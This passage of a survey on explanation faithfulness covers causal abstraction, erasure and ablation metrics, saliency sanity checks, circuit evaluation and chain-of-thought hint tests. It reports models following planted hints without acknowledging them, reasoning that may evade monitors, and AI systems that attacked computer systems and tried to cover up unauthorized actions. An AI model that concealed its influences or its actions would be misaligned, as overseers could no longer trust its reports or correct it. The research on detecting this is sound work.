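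The usual reply is to allow only linear mappings, on the theory that networks store concepts linearly. This makes the test meaningful again for the loan network, because a linear mapping cannot recover the as-if-secured score. The mapping would have to start from 40 and add ten times the first unit's output for secured loans, but start from 60 and subtract ten times the second unit's output for unsecured ones, and a linear mapping has only one starting value.

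Whether the restriction suits real networks is an empirical question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks that store information non-linearly, including one that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. It reports no known example of a non-linear representation playing a causal role in a pretrained large language model. This is only weak support for linear mappings, because researchers who mostly search with linear tools will mostly find linear representations. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough without an assumption about how models encode information. Researchers who claim that a network "implements" an algorithm should therefore say which mappings they allowed.

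### When matching the outputs is enough

For many purposes, the difference between the two networks' internal steps doesn't matter. The refused applicant wants to know what would change the decision, and for either network the answer is a smaller loan or some security. A regulator who asks how scores depend on loan size and security will also get the same answer for both. Describing the units would lengthen the explanation without changing what the applicant or the regulator should do.

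Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend explanatory faithfulness, but they agree that the right level of detail depends on what someone wants to do. A rough account may be enough for someone who only needs to monitor or steer a model, while someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe may need a very precise one. They also think that how to measure precision depends on the user's aims.

Matching outputs is not enough when someone plans to change the model. A repair tested on one loan network might not work on the other, as silencing the first unit showed, and an engineer who knew only the scores might not realize this.

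Matching past outputs is also not enough when the model meets new kinds of input. Suppose the bank starts to offer loans smaller than its current minimum, and someone applies for a secured one with x = −1.5. The original network scores it 45 and refuses it, while the second scores it 50 and approves it. An explanation that only summarised past scores, such as 50 + 10xg, would predict 35, which is wrong for both networks. Someone who knew the steps inside the networks could have predicted both scores correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about large models, which have far too many possible inputs for anyone to check, so a summary of behaviour has to leave some out or lump them together.

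### The turn away from complete accounts

Until recently, some of the largest research teams hoped to explain whole networks in this way. In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and he thought the field was on the right track. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's team published in December that year, reports that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that directly solves problems in AI safety.

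A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies models at other levels of abstraction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while work on tools that translate activations into text was progressing faster. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes examples of these tools.

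This is evidence against expecting a complete account soon, but not proof that one is impossible. The team also had more urgent work to do. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators wanted to know why.

Lindsey's approach still involves studying a model's internals, partly because reading its outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models work out more without writing it down, their outputs show less about how they reached their answers, and investigators have a greater need for even a partial account of what happens inside.

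## How faithfulness is measured, and why the measures disagree

A partial explanation of a model is useful only if people know how far to trust it, so researchers have proposed many ways to score faithfulness. Most involve changing the input, the training data, the weights, or components inside the network, then running the model again and comparing the result with what the explanation implies. The same explanation can score well on one test and badly on another.

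### Counting agreements

Fidelity is the simplest score. It applies to explanations that make predictions of their own, such as a decision tree that stands in for a network:

fidelity = inputs on which the stand-in and the original agree ÷ inputs tested

(Some researchers also use "fidelity" as another word for faithfulness.)

This score measures only whether outputs match, and it counts every input equally. That is a problem when one output is much more common than the others. Suppose a lender refuses 95% of its applicants. A stand-in that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 95%, but applicants can't learn from it how to get a loan. Scoring refusals and approvals separately exposes the problem, because the stand-in matches all of the refusals and none of the approvals.

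### Deleting the evidence

Fidelity cannot score a list of important words, because a list makes no predictions. Erasure tests delete words from the input instead and measure how the output changes. The best-known pair comes from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and others. As Shanklin and colleagues present them, s(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and R is the set of words that the explanation cites:

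comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score, because the prediction depends on the cited words, and a low sufficiency score, because those words are enough to support the prediction.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree when words duplicate each other or work only in combination. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability that "a dull, dreadful film" is a negative review, and the explanation cites "dreadful". Without that word, the probability is still 90%, because "dull" remains, so comprehensiveness is only 0.05. With "dreadful" alone, the probability is 93%, so sufficiency is an excellent 0.02. Now suppose the model assigns a 90% probability that "not good" is negative, and the explanation cites "not". Deleting it leaves "good", and the probability falls to 10%, so comprehensiveness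 is 0.80. But "not" alone gives only 55%, so sufficiency is a poor 0.35.

Both scores also assume that a model's response to a damaged input shows how it used the intact one. This assumption can fail, as it does for the refused applicant's loan (x = 0.8, g = −1, score 42). The network always needs two numbers, so a deleted number must be replaced, often with zero. Setting the size to zero raises the score to 50, a change of 8. Setting security to zero raises it to 40 + 10 × 0.8 = 48, a change of 6. Size therefore seems to matter more.

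Another rule averages the score over the feature's values among the bank's borrowers. Averaging over all loan sizes gives 50, and averaging over secured and unsecured loans gives (58 + 42) / 2, also 50. Each feature now changes the score by 8, so they tie.

The rankings differ because g = 0 describes a loan that is neither secured nor unsecured. No such loan can exist, so training did not constrain the network's score for it. The network gives it 48, the formula 50 + 10xg gives it 50, and a decision tree that checks whether g equals 1 would treat it as unsecured and give it 42. These three models agree on every real loan, but under the zero rule, security is worth 6 points in the network, 8 in the formula and nothing in the tree.

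Tests on photographs have a similar problem. In pixel flipping, researchers mask the pixels that a heat map ranks highest and measure how quickly a classifier's performance falls. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* tried this on the image classifier VGG-16 and found that masking random pixels lowered performance more than masking those chosen by Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method. The test therefore rates a random choice of pixels as a better explanation than Grad-CAM's, probably because scattered holes make a picture unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

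### Retraining after deletion

One answer is to train a model on images with missing pixels, so that such images are not new to it. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a test of this kind by Hooker and others, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). Researchers remove the top-ranked pixels from the training images, for example the top 10%, and train a new classifier on what is left. If the heat maps found the pixels that matter, the new classifier should do much worse, and worse still as more pixels are removed.

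This takes a lot of computation, because every share of removed pixels requires a new model. More seriously, the new model may not work like the original. Suppose the bank holds a property deed for every secured loan and for no others, and records this in a field that its network ignores. If the bank removes g and retrains, the new network can use the deed field instead and score everyone as before. Security would then appear unimportant, even though the original network relied on it. Retraining measures how much information a feature adds to the rest of the data, which is worth knowing but doesn't tell the applicant how much the original network relied on that feature.

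### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, keep the same model but require its training to prepare it for the test. They define faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes and set two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the explanation must predict the effect of each change to within a chosen tolerance ξ:

|observed change in output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

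The other is validity, which means that the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training or that its developers explicitly prepared it for.

Switching the refused applicant's security from −1 to 1 is valid, because half of the bank's loans are secured. An explanation in which security would add 16 points also satisfies agreement, because the score does rise from 42 to 58. Setting g to 0 is not valid. The bank could add a code for "security unknown" and hide the security field in some of the training examples. A network trained to minimise its average squared error would learn to give this applicant 50 when the field was hidden, so hiding it would raise the score by 8.

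Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to find faults in existing methods. A gradient measures the response to a tiny change, so it may badly mispredict the effect of removing a whole word, which violates agreement. They also argue that replacing words with zeros or random words violates validity. Their criticism of replacement is too broad, since a replacement can be ordinary, as the switch to a secured loan is. But they are right that a researcher has to say which changes an explanation covers. For example, an explanation that assigns 16 points to adding security and 16 to cutting the loan to x = −0.8 is faithful for either change alone but not for both together, because their effects cancel out.

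Validity means only that the model has been trained on inputs with missing words, which does not guarantee that it responds to them sensibly. This exposure has to come from the original training or from further training, so it is little help to an auditor who receives a finished model and cannot alter it.

### Scrambling the weights

Randomisation tests make a more basic check of whether an explanation depends at all on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two such tests for heat maps. In one, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. If a map stays the same, it does not depend on the weights that were replaced.

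In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new pictures. If its heat maps looked like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps could not be showing what that second network had learned about how pictures relate to labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients, failed. Its maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at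 once when the researchers took the sign of each score into account.

Adebayo and colleagues gave a good reason not to judge heat maps by eye. Later work supported some of their results but showed that the tests are a poor way to rank methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods on images and found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to scrambling. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

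Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two deeper problems. One is that pure noise passes. A common measure of how similar two maps A and B are includes this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns of random dots have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test records a large change. A method that drew random dots would therefore get close to the best possible result.

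The other problem is that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay the same after scrambling. Suppose the loan network had an input for credit history that its first layer ignored. Scrambling the output layer would not give credit history any effect, so a faithful explanation would score it zero both before and after. Binder and colleagues found a similar effect in ResNet-34, an image classifier with connections that bypass some of its layers. After they scrambled one layer, the network's outputs still correlated with the original ones. They also blurred parts of pictures and measured the effect on the output. In this test, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods that had beaten it in the scrambling test.

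The original argument still holds for a map that does not change when someone randomises all the network's weights. But passing this test is very weak evidence that a map is faithful, and a partial change is hard to interpret without knowing how much the network's behaviour changed.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to the explaining tool instead of the model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders and others with some parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. The partly random ones scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

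They also ran a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of four designs found only 7% to 9% of these features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data.

The comparison with random autoencoders counts less against ordinary ones than it seems to, because one of the partly random designs could still learn a good deal in training. It had to keep each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to the starting one. But the standard scores barely separated ordinary autoencoders from ones with much less freedom to learn, so a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

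### Switching off the rest of the network

In mechanistic interpretability, an explanation is often a circuit, a subset of a network's components that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. They test it by switching off all the other components and checking whether the behaviour remains.

The most studied circuit is in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and others identified it by hand in 2023. Their score uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words:

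logit difference recovered = (circuit's logit for "Mary" − circuit's logit for "John") ÷ (the same difference in the full model) × 100%

The circuit scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small, reasonable changes to the procedure, and some of the results were above 100% or below zero. The score depended on whether they switched off whole components or only the connections between them, whether they did so at every word or only at the words that the circuit specifies, and which replacement values they used. Activations from a different sentence gave lower scores than average activations did.

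The score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the model and 3 for the circuit on one sentence, and 1 for the model and 2 for the circuit on another. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found large differences between sentences in the real circuit, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many individual failures.

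The loan network shows why the replacement value matters. Suppose an engineer claims that the second unit alone scores unsecured loans. Setting the first unit to zero leaves all those scores unchanged, so the claim looks perfect. If the engineer instead sets the first unit to its average output over all loans, 0.5, every unsecured loan gains 5 points and the refused applicant's score rises from 42 to 47, so the claim no longer looks perfect. If the engineer uses the average over unsecured loans only, which is zero, the scores are again unchanged.

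*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not a neutral value for most components of a real network. Replacing a component's output with its average over chosen inputs keeps whatever is constant across those inputs and removes only what varies. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. If the components outside the GPT-2 circuit output their averages over similar sentences, they can still provide the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to determine which name. If they output zero, the circuit also has to determine that a name should come next.

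Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny networks built to run known programs. Earlier researchers had found that three automatic methods did not fully recover the correct circuit. But those researchers had defined the correct circuit by setting components to zero, while the methods swapped in activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used swapping both to define the circuit and to search for it, and had all three methods remove individual connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

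Some newer work corrects for what the network can do with every component switched off. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula, where m is an average measure of performance:

faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m with everything switched off) ÷ (m of the full model − m with everything switched off)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1. The paper also measures completeness, for which researchers switch off the circuit and keep the rest of the model. A perfect completeness score is 0. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean the divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, so a perfect faithfulness score in that paper is 0. Readers therefore can't compare faithfulness scores from the two papers.

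Scores still depend on the replacement values after a baseline is subtracted. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the original GPT-2 circuit this way and reports 0.956 with average activations, 0.644 with activations from other sentences, and 0.906 with values chosen to keep the outputs as close to the model's as possible. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) likewise reports that a stricter replacement rule was much harder to satisfy than replacement with averages.

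Some methods are less sensitive to the choice of replacement rule. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components that take over when others fail. Its ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under four replacement rules, while a ranking based on removing one component at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753. However, these scores measure how well each ranking finds backups, not how faithful a whole circuit is.

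Zhang and colleagues found a further problem when they measured agreement separately for the model's correct and incorrect answers. With average activations, four circuits for the GPT-2 task, one found by hand and three by automatic methods, gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences the model completed correctly, but reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of its mistakes. The model made 225 mistakes on one set of 26,000 sentences, so they would hardly affect an overall fidelity score. The circuit that reproduced the fewest mistakes, one of the three automatic ones, had a faithfulness score of 1.486, meaning it favoured the correct name more strongly than the model did.

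Circuits may reproduce fewer mistakes than correct answers because mistakes are close calls, which any small inaccuracy could reverse. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. The gap shrank on several multiple-choice science tests but remained for every circuit on the GPT-2 task. They then restored some of the attention heads (components that move information between words) that the hand-built circuit had left out. On new sentences, the share of mistakes it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had therefore left out parts of the network that help cause the network's errors. One circuit for a code-completion task did not have this weakness and reproduced 69.4% of the mistakes and 65.6% of the correct answers.

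### What is claimed, compared and combined

Shanklin and colleagues offer the most systematic account of these disagreements. They consider tests of feature scores and lists of cited features, and break each test into three choices. The tester has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number:

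faithfulness = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], over comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here ν is the set of comparisons, ℓ scores the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the scores, usually by averaging them. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form and prove that each rewritten version ranks explanations in the same order as the original.

| Measure | How the tester alters the input | What counts in the explanation's favour |
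|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Makes random changes | The scores predict the change in output |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random sets of features | Sets with higher total scores cause larger falls |
| Comprehensiveness | Deletes the cited features | The output falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Replaces top-ranked regions step by step | The output falls early |
| Prediction gap, important features | Adds noise to top-ranked features | The output moves, up or down |
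| Sufficiency | Keeps only the cited features | The output stays high |
| Insertion | Restores top-ranked pixels to a blurred picture | The output recovers early |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Adds noise to all other features | The output stays put |

They also construct an example in which three of these measures each rank a different explanation highest. A model takes four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation scores every feature, and the two with the highest scores count as the ones it cites.

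| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The scores in the top row match the four falls exactly, so their infidelity, the average squared error of the predicted changes, is zero. But the two features this explanation ranks highest produce an output of only 1 by themselves, so its sufficiency score is 20 − 1 = 19. The explanation in the bottom row has the highest comprehensiveness because deleting the third and fourth features leaves only those same two, and the output falls by 19.

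Better measurement would not settle this, since all nine numbers are exact. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a general requirement for accuracy does not specify what an explanation means. A list of words may mean that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the words are enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Someone therefore has to decide what the explanation is for before choosing a test.

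### Choosing a test for a refused borrower

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to refused applicants. They ask what the notice's form, content rules, and purposes imply for the choice of test. The method they examine, from researchers at Wells Fargo, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It divides the difference in score among groups of related features and reports those with the largest shares.

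Three considerations favour a reference profile close to the pass mark. The notice has to explain why the bank refused a loan instead of approving it. One method in the official guidance compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. Applicants who want to improve need to know where they fell short of qualifying rather than how they differ from an ideal borrower. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrated it with a much more favourable one, set at the 75th percentile of each feature.

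This advice is sensible, but it doesn't always determine the reasons for a refusal. A loan of middling size (x = 0) scores exactly 50 whether it is secured or not, so the bank could compare the refused applicant with either. The unsecured loan differs from the applicant's only in size, so the method attributes all 8 missing points to size. If the reference is the secured loan, both features differ, and the method averages over the two orders in which they could change. Size raises the score by 8 if it changes first and lowers it by 8 if it changes second, so its share is zero and all 8 missing points are attributed to security. Averaging the two references would not help, because it gives g = 0, the impossible loan.

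Shanklin and colleagues do not settle how to treat joint effects. The Wells Fargo method splits them between the features involved, which avoids counting them twice. But as their example of credit history and credit use showed, it can leave out the problem the applicant would gain most by fixing. Measuring each feature's effect separately can miss a joint effect entirely. If a penalty applies when either of two records is bad, and both are, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. The law requires accurate principal reasons but does not specify how to divide a joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues leave the other two choices, what counts as a favourable response and how to combine the results, for later work.

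### One property or several

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single property whose usual definition is incomplete. Their evidence is that all eight measures use the model's outputs to evaluate an explanation and differ only in the details of the claim they test. This explains well why comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree. It also means that neither is the wrong measure in general, though either could be wrong for a particular use.

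However, the eight measures have this in common partly because the framework only covers measures that compare outputs for a fixed model. It excludes measures that retrain the model, and it would need additions to cover scrambled weights or circuits. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to feature scores and cited features. They also acknowledge that faithfulness could be defined differently, to require that the model's internal computation run through the explanation.

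The two loan networks show that this is a real difference and not just another missing detail. They reach the same scores by different steps, so a tester could compare scores on any of the bank's loans, and combine the results in any way, without noticing that an explanation described the wrong steps.

"Faithfulness" is best read as naming at least two properties, accuracy about a model's outputs and accuracy about its internal steps, and each must be specified further before anyone can measure it. Sun (2026) takes a compatible view in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, that no single measure is enough for every task and application. Calling an explanation "90% faithful" therefore means little unless the testers also state what the explanation claims, what they changed, and what they replaced it with.

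## Explanations written by language models

Language models write many explanations of why AI systems behave as they do. In some, a model explains its own answers. Researchers have also trained models to put another model's activations into words. These explanations are the hardest kind to check because they are fluent whether or not they are true. Scoring an explanation also requires a definite claim to test, which ordinary prose often lacks.

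### Planting a hint

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary text, before they answer a question. This text can leave out something that influenced the answer, so it may not fully explain how the model reached it. Turpin and others devised a way to check for this in 2023. They planted a hint that favoured a particular answer and looked at whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the hints regularly swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them.

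In the usual version, researchers ask each question twice. Suppose that a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model gives any answer other than C, they discard the case, because the hint does not seem to have worked. If it switches to C, they check whether the reasoning mentions the professor:

acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

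The researchers know one real cause of the answer, because they supplied it themselves. (A model that varies from run to run will sometimes switch to C by chance, so a few of the silent switches may be innocent.)

Chen and others at Anthropic ran the test with six kinds of hint in 2025. Young reports that, in their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tried similar hints on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Over 41,832 runs, hints moved a model to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge hints.

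DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% this time, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were blunter, the criterion for counting an acknowledgement was probably looser, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The rate therefore depends heavily on the details of the test.

The result also depends on how the cases are classified. Young used two methods on the same cases. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three models judged only the cases without a match.

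| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

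Models acknowledged the professor most often according to the phrase search, but in Claude's judgement they acknowledged only the earlier conversation less often. This is probably because a model can mention the professor and then argue for C as if on the merits. A phrase search counts the mention as an acknowledgement, but a judge may decide that the argument did not depend on the professor.

Where the model mentions the hint matters too, because many users see only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The search was crude, because its keywords included "consistent" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance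 in reasoning that runs to thousands of words. Still, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

Models also acknowledge hints from some sources less often than hints from others. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared hints in the user's message with hints in the output of a tool the model was using. For each source, it multiplied the rate at which a model followed the hint by the share of those cases in which the model didn't mention it. The resulting rate of unacknowledged following was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for hints from tools in all 15 models. This is a concern for AI agents, which get much of their information from tools.

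Results are more encouraging for cues that a model has to decode, such as an answer hidden in an arithmetic expression. If a model must write out the steps to decode the cue correctly, it can hardly use the cue without revealing it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that models tended to write out the steps even when they could have decoded the cue without doing so. Nobody had told these models to conceal anything, though, so the result may not hold for a model with an incentive to hide what it is doing.

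### What a missing hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, objected that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Any short text leaves out most of the model's process, so reasoning that doesn't mention the professor may still be accurate about what it does include.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint test on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then tested these failures in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the model must have been using the text. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failures in many settings, and for 60% in one setting. In another test, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the three models,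 at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

Their most informative test separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It may act directly, or it may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To measure the routes, Zaman and Srivastava mixed prompts and chains of thought from different runs and recorded p, the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer:

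direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose p is 10% with neither the hint nor the reasoning it produced, 40% with only the hint, and 45% with only the reasoning. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. With a data tag that contained the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

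These results are strong evidence that a chain of thought can help determine a model's answer, but they do not show that reading it would reveal why the model gave that answer. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided chemistry argument for C, and the argument then leads it to choose C. The argument would pass the tests above because it helped produce the answer, but a reader would not learn from it that the professor's opinion had determined which side the model argued.

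Zaman and Srivastava also argued that models often leave the hint out for lack of room. They had each model answer the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, the figure for Gemma 3 4B was close to 90%. The other two models stayed below 50%, and with the less conspicuous hints, more attempts barely raised the figure for any of the three.

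This is weaker evidence than it looks. If 2 of 10 chains mention the hint, the chance that at least one sampled chain mentions it is 20% for one attempt and 78% (1 − 56/252) for five. That chance rises with the number of attempts, k, whenever some chains mention the hint, regardless of why the others don't, but a user normally reads one chain rather than the best of 16.

Their counts of mentions were also unreliable. The language model they used as a judge found only 31% of the real mentions of the hint, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the dots test and the forgetting test on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

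The hint test measures whether a model reports an influence that the researchers know about. That matters a great deal to someone who relies on the model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and less to someone who wants to know whether the written steps contributed to the answer.

### Contradictions in ordinary reasoning

Because planted hints are artificial, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models pairs of separate questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, where one answer should be yes and the other no.

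Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. Either argument might seem plausible by itself, but together they suggest that something other than the stated geography produced the answers.

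Arcuschin and colleagues gave 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did far better on one version than on the other and its mistakes matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, compared with only 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

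The wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, which could produce the same pattern without any rationalising. However, the researchers could partly detect the leaning in the models' activations before the reasoning began, which supports their interpretation. A low rate also does not prove faithfulness, because a model could give the same false reason every time. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this and treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient.

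### Explanations that help people predict

Hint tests are also limited because they work only when a hint changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests therefore reveal less as models improve. They propose measuring how much an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases, since a faithful explanation should improve those predictions.

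This is a version of the simulation tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested for people, with language models as the participants. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and has to guess what the first model will say about a similar patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues call the resulting score normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

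NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 33%. A score of 100% means the explanation made prediction perfect, zero means it did not help, and a negative score means it made accuracy worse.

The similar cases came from real datasets on topics such as health, income and staff turnover, and differed from the original in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The average NSG was highest for diagnosing diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

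Mayne and colleagues give figures for ten models. Depending on the model, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the principle would have expected it to continue again.

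When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. In general, models were not least honest about sensitive characteristics. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures come from the difficulty of putting complicated criteria into words.

Random variation explains part of the shortfall, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so their explanations could be much better.

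### Whether prediction amounts to faithfulness

A good NSG might not mean that a model knows anything special about itself, because any sensible remarks about heart disease might help a predictor. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Their average NSG ranged from 30% to 36%, compared with 28% to 33% for the replacements.

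Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to their own criteria. The result is consistent and hard to explain any other way. But in the same data, explanations from a different model gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit. That model had no access to the inner workings of the one it was explaining, so most of the gain cannot be evidence that models accurately report their own workings. It may reflect criteria that the models share, such as treating chest pain during exercise as a bad sign.

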